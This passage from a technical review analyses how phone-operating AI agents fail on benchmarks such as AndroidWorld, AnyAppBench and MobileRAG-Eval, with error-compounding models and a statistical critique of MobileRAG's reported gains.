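| Decisive error | AndroidWorld, Qwen3-VL-8B | AndroidWorld, MobileWeave-8B | AndroidLab, Qwen3-VL-8B | AndroidLab, MobileWeave-8B |
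|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 47 | 36 | 45 | 22 |
| Reasoning and planning | 45 | 42 | 65 | 47 |
| Missing or wrong detail | 16 | 11 | 21 | 15 |
| Couldn't reach the function | 14 | 8 | 26 | 17 |
| Omitted subtask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All failed runs | 122 | 97 | 157 | 101 |

On MobileWorld's longer tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B failed 210 of 234 runs and MobileWeave-8B failed 166. Visual grounding errors accounted for 77 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures and 56 of MobileWeave-8B's, while trouble reaching a function accounted for 32 and 23, respectively.

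The agents did leave out steps, despite the row of zeros for "omitted subtask". That category covers only whole parts of a request that the agent never attempts, and it excludes those skipped because of a false belief. One agent that had to email all the flower pictures in a gallery searched for "flower", got no results, concluded that there were no such pictures and gave up without sending the email. This counts as a reasoning failure. An agent that set an alarm for 10:30 without switching from AM to PM goes under "missing or wrong detail". The method also hides omissions that come after another uncorrected error. If an agent picks the wrong Mike and then forgets to press Send, the table includes only the first error.

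Another test in *MobileWeave* measured skipped parts more directly. It used 42 combined tasks, such as copying an alarm's label into the title of a calendar event. The model could reliably do each part separately but succeeded in only 9.2% of 336 runs when it had to do them together. Fixed rules, with no AI judge, classified the failures from the state of the apps and the pages the agent had visited. In 60 runs, the agent skipped a required part. In another 126, it finished one part and moved on but never reached the place where it could do the next.

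The researchers then trained the model on 200 other tasks, each with several unrelated goals. The number of runs with skipped parts fell from 60 to 12, and failures to reach the next part fell from 126 to 86. When the goals in the training tasks depended on one another, there were 13 runs with skipped parts and 69 failures to reach the next part, and the success rate was 60.1%, compared with 40.8% for unrelated goals. The model could already perform the separate actions before this training, so these omissions came from the way it handled the task as a whole.

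### How errors add up

The earlier calculation multiplied the success rates of individual steps. To see what it assumes, suppose a task has n necessary steps, and let Sᵢ mean that the agent gets step i right. Leaving a step out counts as getting it wrong. The probability of getting all of them right is

P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of getting the next step right, given that everything so far has gone well. If that chance is always p, the product is pⁿ. At p = 0.95, the agent completes about 66% of tasks with 8 necessary steps and 42% of those with 17.

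This version treats every error as fatal. Now let the agent repair a share r of its errors. A step ends up right if the agent gets it right at first, which has probability p, or gets it wrong and then repairs it, which has probability (1 − p)r. So the chance that a step ends up right is

q = p + (1 − p)r = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r),

and the chance of completing the task is qⁿ. If the agent repairs half its errors, q rises from 0.95 to 0.975. Success rises from 66% to 82% over 8 steps, and from 42% to 65% over 17.

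In this model, repairing half of all errors has exactly the same effect as making half as many. With p still at 0.95, the agent would have to fix about 88% of its errors to complete 90% of 17-step tasks. This estimate is optimistic, because repairs take extra steps, which can go wrong themselves or use up the step limit.

Measured success falls as tasks get longer, though not always as fast as the formula predicts. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, GPT-5 completed 43.62% of tasks that take a person up to five steps, 31.43% of those with six to ten, and 14.07% of longer ones. If typical tasks in the three groups take 4, 8 and 12 steps, the result for short tasks implies p ≈ 0.81, and the formula then predicts 19% and 8% for the other two groups, which is lower than the measured rates. One possible reason is that some failures have little to do with length. An agent that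 misunderstands the request will fail whether the task has three steps or many, and counting such failures as step errors makes the estimate of p too low. Still, no model tested on *APPSim-Bench* completed more than 33.33% of the longest tasks.

### Why errors are not independent

Agents can undo many wrong taps, such as opening the wrong menu, so pⁿ underestimates their success rate. The formula also counts these errors the same as ones that are much harder to undo, such as texting the wrong contact.

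A false belief, by contrast, lowers the chance of repair. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which studies agents on websites, operating systems and robots, describes "history error accumulation", in which an early command fails, the agent goes on reasoning as though it had succeeded, and its picture of the situation drifts further from the truth. On a phone, an agent that wrongly thinks it has sent a message has no reason to reopen the conversation, and everything it does next may be sensible given that belief. The chance of repairing this error is close to zero, compared with close to one for a wrong menu. A single value of r can't represent both cases, and GUI-RobustEval suggests that r also shrinks with every step the agent takes before it notices the error.

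When one error causes others, pⁿ can greatly underestimate how many runs go perfectly for a given step accuracy. Suppose 100 runs of 17 steps each contain 85 wrong steps among the 1,700, for a step accuracy of 95%. If the errors fall at random, about 42 runs will contain none. If false beliefs cause errors in clusters of five, with at most one cluster per run, only 17 runs will contain errors and the other 83 will be flawless. The runs that do go wrong are then much harder to rescue than a constant r implies.

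Correcting one error may not be enough to complete a task. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) describes an agent that had to resend a text in Simple SMS Messenger. It first long-pressed in the list of conversations, which was the wrong place. It then opened the right conversation and long-pressed the sent message, but that didn't work either. The remaining option was to type the text again and press Send. The agent never tried this, so the message didn't go out.

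### Checking every action

The usual way to break such a chain is reflection, in which the model checks the result of each action, as in M3A and AutoTask. In Mobile-Agent-E, a component called the Action Reflector checks whether the action worked at least in part, led to the wrong page, or changed nothing. If the action failed, it records the error and its possible causes and solutions.

Wang and colleagues add a second level to this. One component, the Operator, chooses the taps, and another, the Manager, keeps the overall plan. After one failure, the Operator tries to fix the problem itself. After two failures in a row, the software raises a flag and gives the Manager the recent errors so that it can change the plan or the current subgoal, which Wang and colleagues call error escalation.

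In one example, the task was to look up three products on Walmart. The agent had searched for ribeye steak and wanted fresh oranges next. It used a stored sequence of actions that typed the new words into the search bar without clearing the old ones. The Action Reflector reported the error, but the subgoal stayed the same, and the Operator failed again. The Manager then broke the subgoal into smaller steps, starting with tapping the "x" that clears the search bar, and this worked. The agent had to recover quickly because the tests ended a run after three failures in a row.

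Wang and colleagues tested the agent on 25 tasks, 19 of which needed more than one app. People scored each run against a list of things a satisfied user would expect. With GPT-4o as the backbone model, Mobile-Agent-E met 75.1% of these criteria, compared with 53.0% for Mobile-Agent-v2. The share of correct actions rose from 73.2% to 85.9%, and abnormal endings fell from 52.0% to 32.0% of tasks. Abnormal endings also became less common with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 32.0% to 12.0%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 64.0% to 48.0%).

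It isn't clear how much of this comes from escalation. Mobile-Agent-v2 already had a reflection component, and with GPT-4o its judgements were right 96.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the new agent, so better reflection can't explain much of the difference. The new agent also had a separate planner and a note-taking component, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it with only escalation switched off. Their measure of abnormal endings also leaves out early stopping. It counts runs that hit a limit or crash, but not runs in which the agent visits two shops out of three and declares success.

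Checking actions one at a time can miss omitted steps. Reflection checks whether the last action did what the agent intended. If the agent never intends to press Send, there is no action to check, and every action it did take may pass. Catching an omission requires comparing what the agent has done with everything the user asked for.

Zheng and colleagues combine the two kinds of check. After each action, an extra model call updates a summary of the task, a list of finished and unfinished subgoals, and a judgement of whether the last action worked. The agent receives all three before its next action. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-plus with and without the additions.

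| Information added | MobileWorld (%) | AndroidWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.00 | 61.21 |
| All three parts | 55.00 | 57.76 |
| All except the summary | 50.00 | 59.48 |
| All except the list of subgoals | 49.00 | 61.21 |
| All except the check on the last action | 48.00 | 63.79 |

On 100 MobileWorld tasks, Zheng and colleagues' full version gained 12 points. Removing any one part reduced the gain by five to seven points, so both tracking progress and checking actions seem to matter in long tasks. A second model, Kimi K2.5, gained nine points. On the shorter tasks of AndroidWorld, Kimi K2.5 gained 3.45 points and Qwen3.5-plus lost the same amount, which is four tasks out of 116. Qwen3.5-plus did best there without the check on its last action. Zheng and colleagues think the check adds noise when a task is short and stays in one app. Their list of subgoals can also be too detailed.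 In one run, it led the agent to inspect items one by one when looking at the whole screen would have been enough, and the agent ran out of steps.

Training can build some of this checking into the agent itself. *MobileWeave* let its model work until it repeated an action on an unchanged screen, then had GPT-6.1 Sol explain the problem and take one step to get the model moving again. *MobileWeave* then trained the model on the runs that went on to succeed. On AndroidWorld, the number of runs with three or more identical, useless actions in a row fell from 12.0 to 6.7, and task success rose from 53.4% to 56.0%. On AndroidLab, such runs fell from 15.0 to 10.3, and success rose from 59.2% to 64.5%.

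### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checker that is right 97% of the time can still miss much more than 3% of errors, because most actions are correct and therefore easy to approve. With GPT-4o, 14.1% of Mobile-Agent-E's actions were wrong, as were 2.6% of its reflections, which check those actions. If all the wrong reflections were missed errors, about 18% of the wrong actions went unnoticed. The same calculation gives 34% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are upper limits, since some of the wrong reflections may have been false alarms.

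The errors a checker misses are unlikely to be a random sample. If a model mistakes an "attach a file" icon for Send, the same model may well make that mistake again when it looks at the next screenshot. Suppose half of an agent's errors come from misread screens, and the checker misreads those screens in the same way. Even if it catches and fixes all the other errors, r can't exceed one half, and the agent that gets 95% of its steps right will complete a 17-step task at most about 65% of the time.

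Wang and colleagues describe an error that their agent's own check failed to catch. The agent has stored sequences of actions, each with a condition that the Operator must verify before using the sequence. In one task, the agent needed to return to Walmart and search for the last product. It opened the list of recent apps, then started a stored search sequence before entering Walmart. The sequence requires a search bar, and there was none on the screen. The condition was correct, but the model misjudged whether the screen met it. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the check to a separate agent or improving the agent's perception.

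A faulty progress list may be worse than none. Zheng and colleagues warn that if the updating model wrongly marks a subgoal as complete, the agent will base its later decisions on that entry. If an unsent message is marked as "sent", for example, the agent has even less reason to look again. It could help to check the conversation above the message box, where a sent message appears, because the text in the box looks much the same whether or not the agent believes it pressed Send.

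More checking can also do harm by itself. When Bu and colleagues trained a model on examples of agents reflecting on mistakes, it did best on OSWorld when these examples made up 10% of the training data, with a success rate of 21.4%. At 30%, the rate was 14.8%, lower than with no such examples. Reflections on errors made by agents helped more than reflections on errors made by people, raising success from 15.3% to 18.8%, compared with 16.1%.

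## Do agents fail because they do not know the app?

The case for a local knowledge base depends on the assumption that agents know how to operate a phone in general but lack facts about particular apps. If that is right, an agent that can do a job in one app should often fail at the same job in another. Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* with AnyAppBench, a benchmark that keeps the user's goal fixed and changes only the app. All 13 agents did worse in the new apps, though missing knowledge isn't the only possible reason.

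### One task, several apps

AnyAppBench has ten tasks in each of ten categories, such as contacts, calendars, maps and text messages. Of the 100 task ideas, 48 come from AndroidWorld, as do 11 of the 52 apps. Tran and colleagues added the rest and paired each task with every app in its category, making 520 pairs.

Within a category, the instruction, starting state, step limit and condition for success stay the same across apps. If the task is to set an alarm for 6 pm, the agent succeeds when an active alarm exists for that time, whichever clock app it used. A script written for each task-app pair checks the result. Tran and colleagues kept a pair only if a person could finish the task with the same six basic actions as the agent. They fixed the list of apps before testing any agent and left out apps with nearly identical interfaces.

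Older tests also included unseen apps. AndroidControl, the collection of recordings described in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), has a separate test for them. But it doesn't run the same task live in several interchangeable apps, so a low score on unseen apps could reflect harder tasks rather than unfamiliarity with the apps.

### The drop in new apps

Eleven of the agents worked from the user's instruction without a separate model to locate targets. With every app weighted equally, they succeeded 38.7% of the time in the original AndroidWorld apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 points (confidence interval 9.1 to 14.1). The interval comes from resampling individual results, so it probably understates the uncertainty from having only 11 original apps.

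The exact size of the drop also depends on which clock app counts as the original. Google Clock is the original in some of the paper's tables, but another table lists a different app called Clock. The reported drop for all 13 agents is 12 points, while the app-by-app results give about 15 points with Google Clock as the original and about 10 with Clock.

The table shows success rates for some of the agents, separating the tasks based on AndroidWorld from those that Tran and colleagues added.

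| Agent | AndroidWorld tasks, original apps (%) | AndroidWorld tasks, new apps (%) | Added tasks, original apps (%) | Added tasks, new apps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1 | 52.1 | 79.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 19.1 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5 | 28.8 | 39.8 | 28.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 31.6 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7 | 17.7 | 21.4 | 15.7 |
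| Average of all 13 | 46.0 | 32.7 | 45.2 | 31.4 |

Strong agents often lost the most. Gemini-3.1-Pro's success rate on the AndroidWorld tasks fell by 29 percentage points, and Qwen3-VL-8B's by only three. This is partly because weak agents started with lower success rates. As a share of its original success rate, Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 36%, slightly less than GUI-Owl-7B (38%).

Results varied widely between apps, which the averages don't show. For most agents, the standard deviation across the new apps was between 20 and 37 points. On the AndroidWorld contact tasks, the 13 agents averaged 84.6% in Google Contacts, 62.8% in Simple Contacts Pro SE and 9.0% in Connect You. A user's choice of contacts app can therefore matter more than the choice of agent.

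### Knowing what to do and knowing where to do it

In one test, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact for Jack White and mark it as a favourite. It succeeded in Google Contacts. In Right Contact, it entered the name and number but did not finish saving the contact and marking it as a favourite. It may have forgotten those steps, or known them but been unable to find the controls.

Tran and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by giving agents a short list of sub-goals for each task. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the lists from the task instructions, without seeing the app. In the Jack White example, the sub-goals might be to open a new contact, enter the details, save it and mark it as a favourite. Agents got the same list in every app, so it didn't show where anything was. Five small agents, with four to eight billion parameters, did the tasks with and without the lists.

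| Category | Without sub-goals (%) | With sub-goals (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 51.1 | 59.9 | +8.8 |
| File managers | 30.3 | 35.3 | +5.0 |
| Contacts | 20.0 | 21.7 | +1.6 |
| Maps | 30.0 | 31.3 | +1.3 |
| Clocks | 53.7 | 53.7 | 0.0 |
| Music | 5.5 | 4.7 | −0.8 |
| Finance | 21.5 | 19.2 | −2.4 |
| To-do lists | 10.0 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Notes | 29.8 | 24.7 | −5.2 |
| Calendars | 25.7 | 18.4 | −7.3 |

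Success rose by 3.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.1) across the first five categories and fell by 3.5 points (2.0 to 5.0) across the other five. Over all 5,165 pairs of runs, the lists turned 402 failures into successes and 431 successes into failures, so there was no overall gain.

The lists did not reliably help with unfamiliar apps either. In the first five categories, they helped more in the original apps (6.2 points) than in the new ones (2.3 points), although the difference could be due to chance. In the other five, they did more harm in the original apps than in the new ones.

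Tran and colleagues conclude that the agents did not know where to find things in an unfamiliar interface. That fits the results, but a list written without seeing the app can be incomplete or wrong, and following a bad list may itself cause an agent to fail. Qwen3-VL-8B accounted for much of the harm, losing 10.7 points in the second group of categories. The experiment also did not test Gemini-3.1-Pro or GPT-5.1 as acting agents, so it can't explain why they lost so much.

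"Where" can mean the route to a function within the app (for example, favourites are in a contact's overflow menu) or the position of that menu on the current screen. A stored note or an app map could supply the route, but not reliably the position.

### Labels for the failed runs

Tran and colleagues also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the main cause of 4,529 failed runs in the first five categories. A planning failure means the agent's strategy was wrong or incomplete, which includes leaving out a step or stopping early. A grounding failure means the strategy was reasonable but the agent carried it out on the wrong element or screen. The other labels cover a mixture of both, faults in the agent's software, faults in the app or the test, and unknown causes. Qwen3-VL-30B then labelled the same runs.

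The two judges chose the same label only 25.9% of the time. Gemini attributed most failures to planning, while Qwen more often attributed them to grounding and the agent's software. Human annotators labelled 559 failed runs from all ten categories. Gemini's labels matched theirs 45.1% of the time, and Qwen's matched 36.4% of the time. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.13 for Qwen.

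Tran and colleagues therefore rely on a coarser split between failures that involve planning or grounding and all others. Gemini's labels matched the human labels 75.3% of the time and Qwen's 68.6%. But people put 396 of the 559 runs (70.8%) in the planning or grounding group, so a judge that put every run there would have matched the human labels more often than Qwen and almost as often as Gemini.

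The human labels are more useful, though each run had only one annotator. The annotators attributed 194 failures to grounding, 151 to planning and 51 to both. Even these labels can't show how many failures came from not knowing the app. An agent that doesn't know which icon means "favourite" and one that knows but taps beside it could both get the grounding label. An agent that skips a step because the app hides it could get the planning label.

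### Other explanations for the drop

Weak visual grounding could produce the same drop, if agents find it harder to recognise controls that look unfamiliar. The two remaining agents in AnyAppBench used Gemini-3.1-Pro or GPT-5.1 to decide what to do and a separate 72-billion-parameter model to find the target on the screen. On the AndroidWorld tasks, this setup cut Gemini-3.1-Pro's drop from 29.0 points to 12.8, but on the added tasks the drop grew from 20.1 to 27.3. GPT-5.1's drop also shrank on one set of tasks and grew on the other. Better grounding alone therefore doesn't seem to close the gap, unless the separate model is also worse at finding targets in unfamiliar apps.

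Some apps are harder to use than others. Markor is one of AndroidWorld's original apps, yet without sub-goals the five small agents completed none of their 100 runs in it. In the four new note-taking apps, they completed between 33% and 41%. Since the step limit is the same in every app, longer menus or more confirmation screens also leave an agent fewer steps to recover from mistakes. Most categories have only one original app, so if that app is easy, AnyAppBench will show a drop on the new apps even for an agent that knows all the apps equally well.

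Agents may also have trained on the original apps. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, point out that some earlier work trained and tested agents on the same tasks. UI Voyager-4B seems to have been familiar with the AndroidWorld tasks. In the original apps, it completed 53.9% of them but 23.2% of the added tasks, and most of that difference disappeared in new apps. Tran and colleagues can't confirm this because they generally don't know what data the agents trained on. Familiarity with particular tasks can't explain the average drop, however, because it was about the same on the AndroidWorld tasks (13 points) as on the added ones (14 points).

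Gu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model by trial and error in AndroidWorld, then tested it on three kinds of unfamiliar task. Its success rate rose by 21.8 percentage points on new versions of tasks it had practised, 15.7 points on new kinds of task in the same apps, and 8.3 points in new apps. The last gain amounts to four of 48 test tasks, which covered only five apps, and the tasks were new as well as the apps. Still, the order of the gains is what one would expect if much of what a model learns is specific to the apps it practises on.

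The training-exposure explanation therefore overlaps with the missing-knowledge explanation. A model that has practised in Google Contacts has learned how that app works, but may have learned nothing about Right Contact. A written note about the app may still help less than practice, because practice can also improve how the model recognises and operates the controls.

### What happens when agents get the missing knowledge

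AnyAppBench supports the view that agents fail because they do not know the app. It never gave an agent facts about the app it was using, so it did not test whether such facts reduce failures. Two other studies come closer to testing this.

In *GUI Knowledge Bench*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge separately from visual grounding by marking the relevant element on the screenshot and asking questions about it. They then turned 39 of the questions into tasks and gave them to five models. No model completed a task after getting the matching question wrong, and Shi and colleagues concluded that this knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. Their evidence that it is necessary is weak, because two of the models completed no tasks at all. They have better evidence that it is not sufficient, since the best model completed only 20% of the tasks even after a correct answer.

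Shi and colleagues also supplied knowledge directly, in desktop software. UI-TARS-1.5-7B repeatedly failed to add a note to a presentation, inserting comments or text boxes instead, because it lacked the information that the View button opens the notes area. It succeeded once it was given that information. Across the OSWorld desktop tasks, however, most of its failures remained even with a plan. Its success rate was 24.8% without an added plan, 28.2% with plans written by people, and 30.8% with plans written by OpenAI's o3 model.

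*CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a phone agent on 12 apps and tested it in 13 others. It gave the agent notes about procedures, common failures and ways to check that a task was finished. Notes from similar apps raised the agent's success rate from 38.6% to 43.3%, and further notes from its own practice in the new apps raised it to 48.1%. The practice tasks differed in kind from the test tasks, so the agent wasn't just repeating what it had done in practice.

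The notes from similar apps contained no button names or positions, yet their general advice on what to do helped, which complicates Tran and colleagues' conclusion. The advice may have helped because it came from real runs and included failures and completion checks, whereas Gemini generated its lists from the instruction alone.

Almost all of the improvement was in app categories the agent already had experience with, such as a second calendar app after training on a first. There, the two kinds of notes together raised success from 47.2% to 63.9%. In new categories, where the agent had no notes from similar apps, practice raised success only from 29.4% to 31.4%. An agent that rarely succeeds has few good runs to learn from. During practice in Chrome, for example, the agent completed no tasks in the first 11 rounds.

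## How does MobileRAG use a local list of apps, and does it reduce errors?

MobileRAG, the agent whose test tasks include the café errand, has a searchable list of the apps on the phone and can open any of them directly. Loo and colleagues propose this list, called LocalRAG, as a remedy for operational errors and omitted steps. Their agent did better with LocalRAG than without it. But the list covers only what each app is for, so it can't help the agent use the contact fields, clock faces and Send buttons inside the apps.

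Opening an app feels like a single step to a person, but an agent that works from the screen may have to return to the home screen, swipe up to the app menu, scroll, recognise the icon, tap it and check what opened. It may have to repeat these steps for each app a task involves.

### Choosing an app by its description

LocalRAG's store has one entry per installed app. Each entry's text comes from the "About this app" section of the app's Google Play page, which describes what the app does rather than how to operate it.

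To search these entries, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned BGE-small, a small text-embedding model, to match requests with apps. A language model wrote requests a user might make of each app, based on the app's description. It also wrote requests that none of the apps could handle, which the researchers labelled "None". They then used contrastive learning, which moves the vector for a request closer to the vector for the right app's description and further from the others.

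They don't give their training formula, but a common one is

L = −log [exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(q, dᵢ)/τ)],

where q is the request, d⁺ is the description of the right app, the sum covers all the descriptions in the comparison, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences between scores. The loss L is close to zero when the right app scores well above the rest.

When a user makes a request, LocalRAG works as follows:

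1. The retriever gives the backbone model the three apps whose descriptions best match the request, with each one's name, description, similarity score and package name (the identifier Android uses for the app).
2. The model chooses an app, and software launches it by its package name. The agent doesn't have to find an icon.
3. If the best score is below a threshold, LocalRAG reports that no suitable app is installed. The agent can then download one from the Play Store and add it to the list.

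### A worked example

Suppose a phone has five apps and the threshold is 0.60. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| App | "Find a coffee shop near me" | "Let me watch Squid Game" | "Identify this birdsong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Chrome | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Notes | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Messages | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| YouTube | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

In the coffee shop example, LocalRAG gives the model three apps: Maps, Chrome and Notes. The model picks Maps, and the software launches it. If this were a training example with τ = 0.1, Maps would get about 87% of the total in the formula, giving a loss of 0.135.

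For the birdsong, the best score is only 0.45, so the agent looks for a suitable app in the Play Store.

The Squid Game request wrongly matches YouTube. The series is on Netflix, but YouTube scores 0.74 because its description is about watching videos. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would reject YouTube and still accept Maps, but it would also reject more correct apps whose descriptions are worded differently from the request. The agent might then install an app the user didn't need.

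Loo and colleagues don't report their threshold, how often the retriever puts the right app in its top three, or how often it wrongly rejects every app. They measure only the final choice of app, which also depends on the backbone model. MobileRAG always chose the right app with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and did so 96.3% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Web search and past runs

MobileRAG has a second component, InterRAG, for facts that aren't in the app descriptions. When a request contains something unfamiliar, such as the name of a new series, InterRAG searches Google and gives the model the titles and summaries of the ten most relevant results. In the Squid Game example, the results should show that the series is on Netflix, and LocalRAG can then check whether the app is installed.

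The third component, MemRAG, stores successful runs. MobileRAG consults it first, comparing the new request with earlier ones. If the new request is identical to an earlier one, the agent repeats the recorded steps without planning them again. If it is only similar, with a similarity score above 0.8, the model gets the old steps as guidance. Otherwise, the agent starts from scratch.

The evidence for MemRAG is limited. In a test on 15 requests, it raised the number of successful tasks from 13 (86.7%) to 14 (93.3%). The average number of steps fell from 10.6 to 8.2, but much of that reduction may come from repetition. The agent had already carried out five of the requests, and a sixth repeated one of those word for word. Another five were below the 0.8 threshold, so MemRAG should not have helped with them. Only the remaining four test whether a similar run helps with a new task.

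Replaying old steps can also fail if the phone isn't in the same state as before. In *MAS-Bench*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent recordings of whole tasks that it could replay with a single command. The replays worked only 10% of the time. The agent completed 34% of its tasks with them, compared with 43% without them.

### The 80-task test

To test the whole system, Loo and colleagues built MobileRAG-Eval, a set of 80 tasks in 20 apps. They took 44 tasks from the test set for Mobile-Agent-v2 and wrote 36 new ones. Twenty tasks involve more than one app, and 30 apparently don't name the app to use. The average task takes about eight operations.

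The researchers designed many of the new tasks to require outside information, so the benchmark suits an agent with built-in web search. In one task, the agent must download the app for watching Squid Game, and in another it must look up the date of the next Winter Olympics opening ceremony and set a calendar reminder.

The researchers compared MobileRAG with three earlier agents on an emulated Pixel 9, using GPT-4o as the backbone model. They also ran MobileRAG without LocalRAG and without InterRAG.

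| Agent | Right app chosen (%) | Correct actions (%) | Sub-goals reached (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v1 | 76.3 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 47.5 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 77.5 | 71.2 | 66.3 | 52.5 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 92.9 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 72.5 |
| MobileRAG | 100.0 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 80.0 |
| MobileRAG without LocalRAG | 93.8 | 75.4 | 82.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileRAG without InterRAG | 88.1 | 85.3 | 79.7 | 65.0 |

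On a real phone, a Xiaomi 15 Pro, MobileRAG completed 82.5% of the tasks, or two more than on the emulator.

The choice of backbone model affected task completion about as much as LocalRAG did. On the emulator, MobileRAG completed 83.8% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 71.3% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Removing LocalRAG from the GPT-4o version lowered completion by the same 12.5 points. Loo and colleagues didn't run the earlier agents with Claude or Gemini, so it isn't clear whether MobileRAG's lead holds with other models. They also don't report whether MemRAG's memory was empty at the start of the 80 tasks.

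The MobileRAG paper treats the perfect score for choosing apps as confirmation that LocalRAG works. But the score fell further without InterRAG, which searches the web (to 88.1%), than without LocalRAG (to 93.8%). Web search therefore seems to have contributed at least as much as LocalRAG to choosing the right app.

### Fewer steps and fewer wrong actions

LocalRAG's clearest effect was to cut MobileRAG's average from 11.42 steps per task to 9.15. The steps spent opening apps fell from 3.12 to 1.86, which accounts for a little over half of the reduction. The rest came from other parts of the tasks, perhaps because the agent less often had to back out of the wrong app.

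Multiplying the number of steps by the share of wrong actions gives a rough count of errors per task. With LocalRAG, this count fell from about 2.8 (24.6% of 11.42 steps) to about 1.2 (13.6% of 9.15 steps), while the number of correct steps fell much less, from about 8.6 to 7.9. LocalRAG therefore mostly removed wrong actions, which is the best evidence that it reduces operational errors.

This also helps explain why MobileRAG had a slightly lower share of correct actions than Mobile-Agent-E. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and gets one wrong, for a score of 90%. If a direct launch removes two easy, correct steps, the same error lowers the score to 87.5%. Loo and colleagues don't report how many steps Mobile-Agent-E took. If it took more than about ten per task, it made more wrong actions than MobileRAG despite its better percentage.

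In the MobileRAG paper's tests with three-app tasks, Mobile-Agent-E called its model an average of 8.0 times to open the apps, compared with 4.3 times for MobileRAG. With two apps, the averages were 4.8 and 3.7, and with one app both agents needed 1.9 calls. The paper also reports that MobileRAG needed 1.0 action to open apps, whether a task involved one, two or three. Three apps require at least three launches, so this is presumably a count per app, while the figures for the other agents look like totals.

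### Which errors made tasks fail?

In tests, 86.4% of MobileRAG's actions were correct. If every error made the task fail, it would complete about 31% of eight-step tasks (0.864⁸). It completed 80%, so it must have repaired most of its errors, or they did no harm.

As a rough estimate from the earlier repair formula, only about a fifth of MobileRAG's errors can have done lasting damage, because an agent that completes 80% of eight-step tasks must end up getting each step right about 97.2% of the time (0.8^(1/8)). The table applies the same calculation to the other versions and to Mobile-Agent-E.

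| Agent | Predicted success if every error is fatal (%) | Measured success (%) | Errors repaired or harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRAG | 31 | 80.0 | 80 |
| MobileRAG without LocalRAG | 10 | 67.5 | 81 |
| MobileRAG without InterRAG | 28 | 65.0 | 64 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 35 | 72.5 | 68 |

Removing LocalRAG made errors more common but no more likely to make a task fail. Removing InterRAG barely changed the share of wrong actions, but more of the errors made the task fail. This makes sense because an agent that opens the wrong streaming service can fail the task even if it makes no mistakes within the app.

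Mobile-Agent-E looks more like the version of MobileRAG without InterRAG. It made about the same proportion of errors as the full MobileRAG, but its errors did more damage. MobileRAG's lead over Mobile-Agent-E may therefore come more from web search than from the local list. This reading is rough because the calculation assumes that every task has eight steps and that errors are independent, and different results on a handful of tasks would change the percentages.

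### How large is the improvement?

Loo and colleagues report a 10.3% improvement over Mobile-Agent-E, which is the relative increase from 72.5% to 80.0%. The absolute difference is 7.5 percentage points, or 64 completed tasks instead of 58.

A difference of six tasks out of 80 could easily be due to chance. If the two sets of results were independent samples, equally good agents would differ by at least this much about 27% of the time (p ≈ 0.27). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +21 percentage points.

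The samples weren't independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks. A paired test uses only the tasks that one agent completed and the other didn't. If MobileRAG completed everything Mobile-Agent-E did plus six more tasks, an exact paired test gives p ≈ 0.03. If it completed eight tasks that Mobile-Agent-E didn't but failed two that Mobile-Agent-E completed, p ≈ 0.11. Loo and colleagues published only the totals, which fit both cases.

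The evidence that the components help MobileRAG itself is somewhat stronger. The full version completed 10 more tasks than the version without LocalRAG (p ≈ 0.07 if the samples are treated as independent) and 12 more than the version without InterRAG (p ≈ 0.03).

However, both reduced versions did worse than Mobile-Agent-E, which has neither component. Without LocalRAG, MobileRAG got 75.4% of its actions right, while Mobile-Agent-E got 87.6% right without a local app list. The 12.5-point gain from adding LocalRAG therefore shows how much MobileRAG depends on it. Mobile-Agent-E might gain much less from LocalRAG, because it already chose the right app 92.9% of the time.

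Repeating the test would help, but Loo and colleagues don't report any repeated runs. They posted the paper on 4 September 2025, and no revised version or independent replication appears to have followed by December 2026. Park, Lee and Kim (2025) used the name MobileRAG for an unrelated method of running retrieval on a device, so its results don't count as a replication.

### Did it reduce omitted steps?

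Loo and colleagues never counted omitted steps, though they repeatedly present LocalRAG as a remedy for them. Their closest measure is the share of sub-goals the agent reached, which rose from 82.1% without LocalRAG to 91.2% with it, so the agent missed about half as many. It may have missed a sub-goal because it skipped a step, tapped the wrong thing or never found the right app.

*MobileWeave* comes closer to a direct test because it counts omitted subtasks, but a test of LocalRAG would also have to check for smaller omissions, such as not saving a form.

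LocalRAG could plausibly prevent some omissions. In the café errand, an agent that can't find Messages might stop after finding the café. Direct access to Messages would let it at least start the second half. Shorter runs also leave the agent with less history to keep track of.

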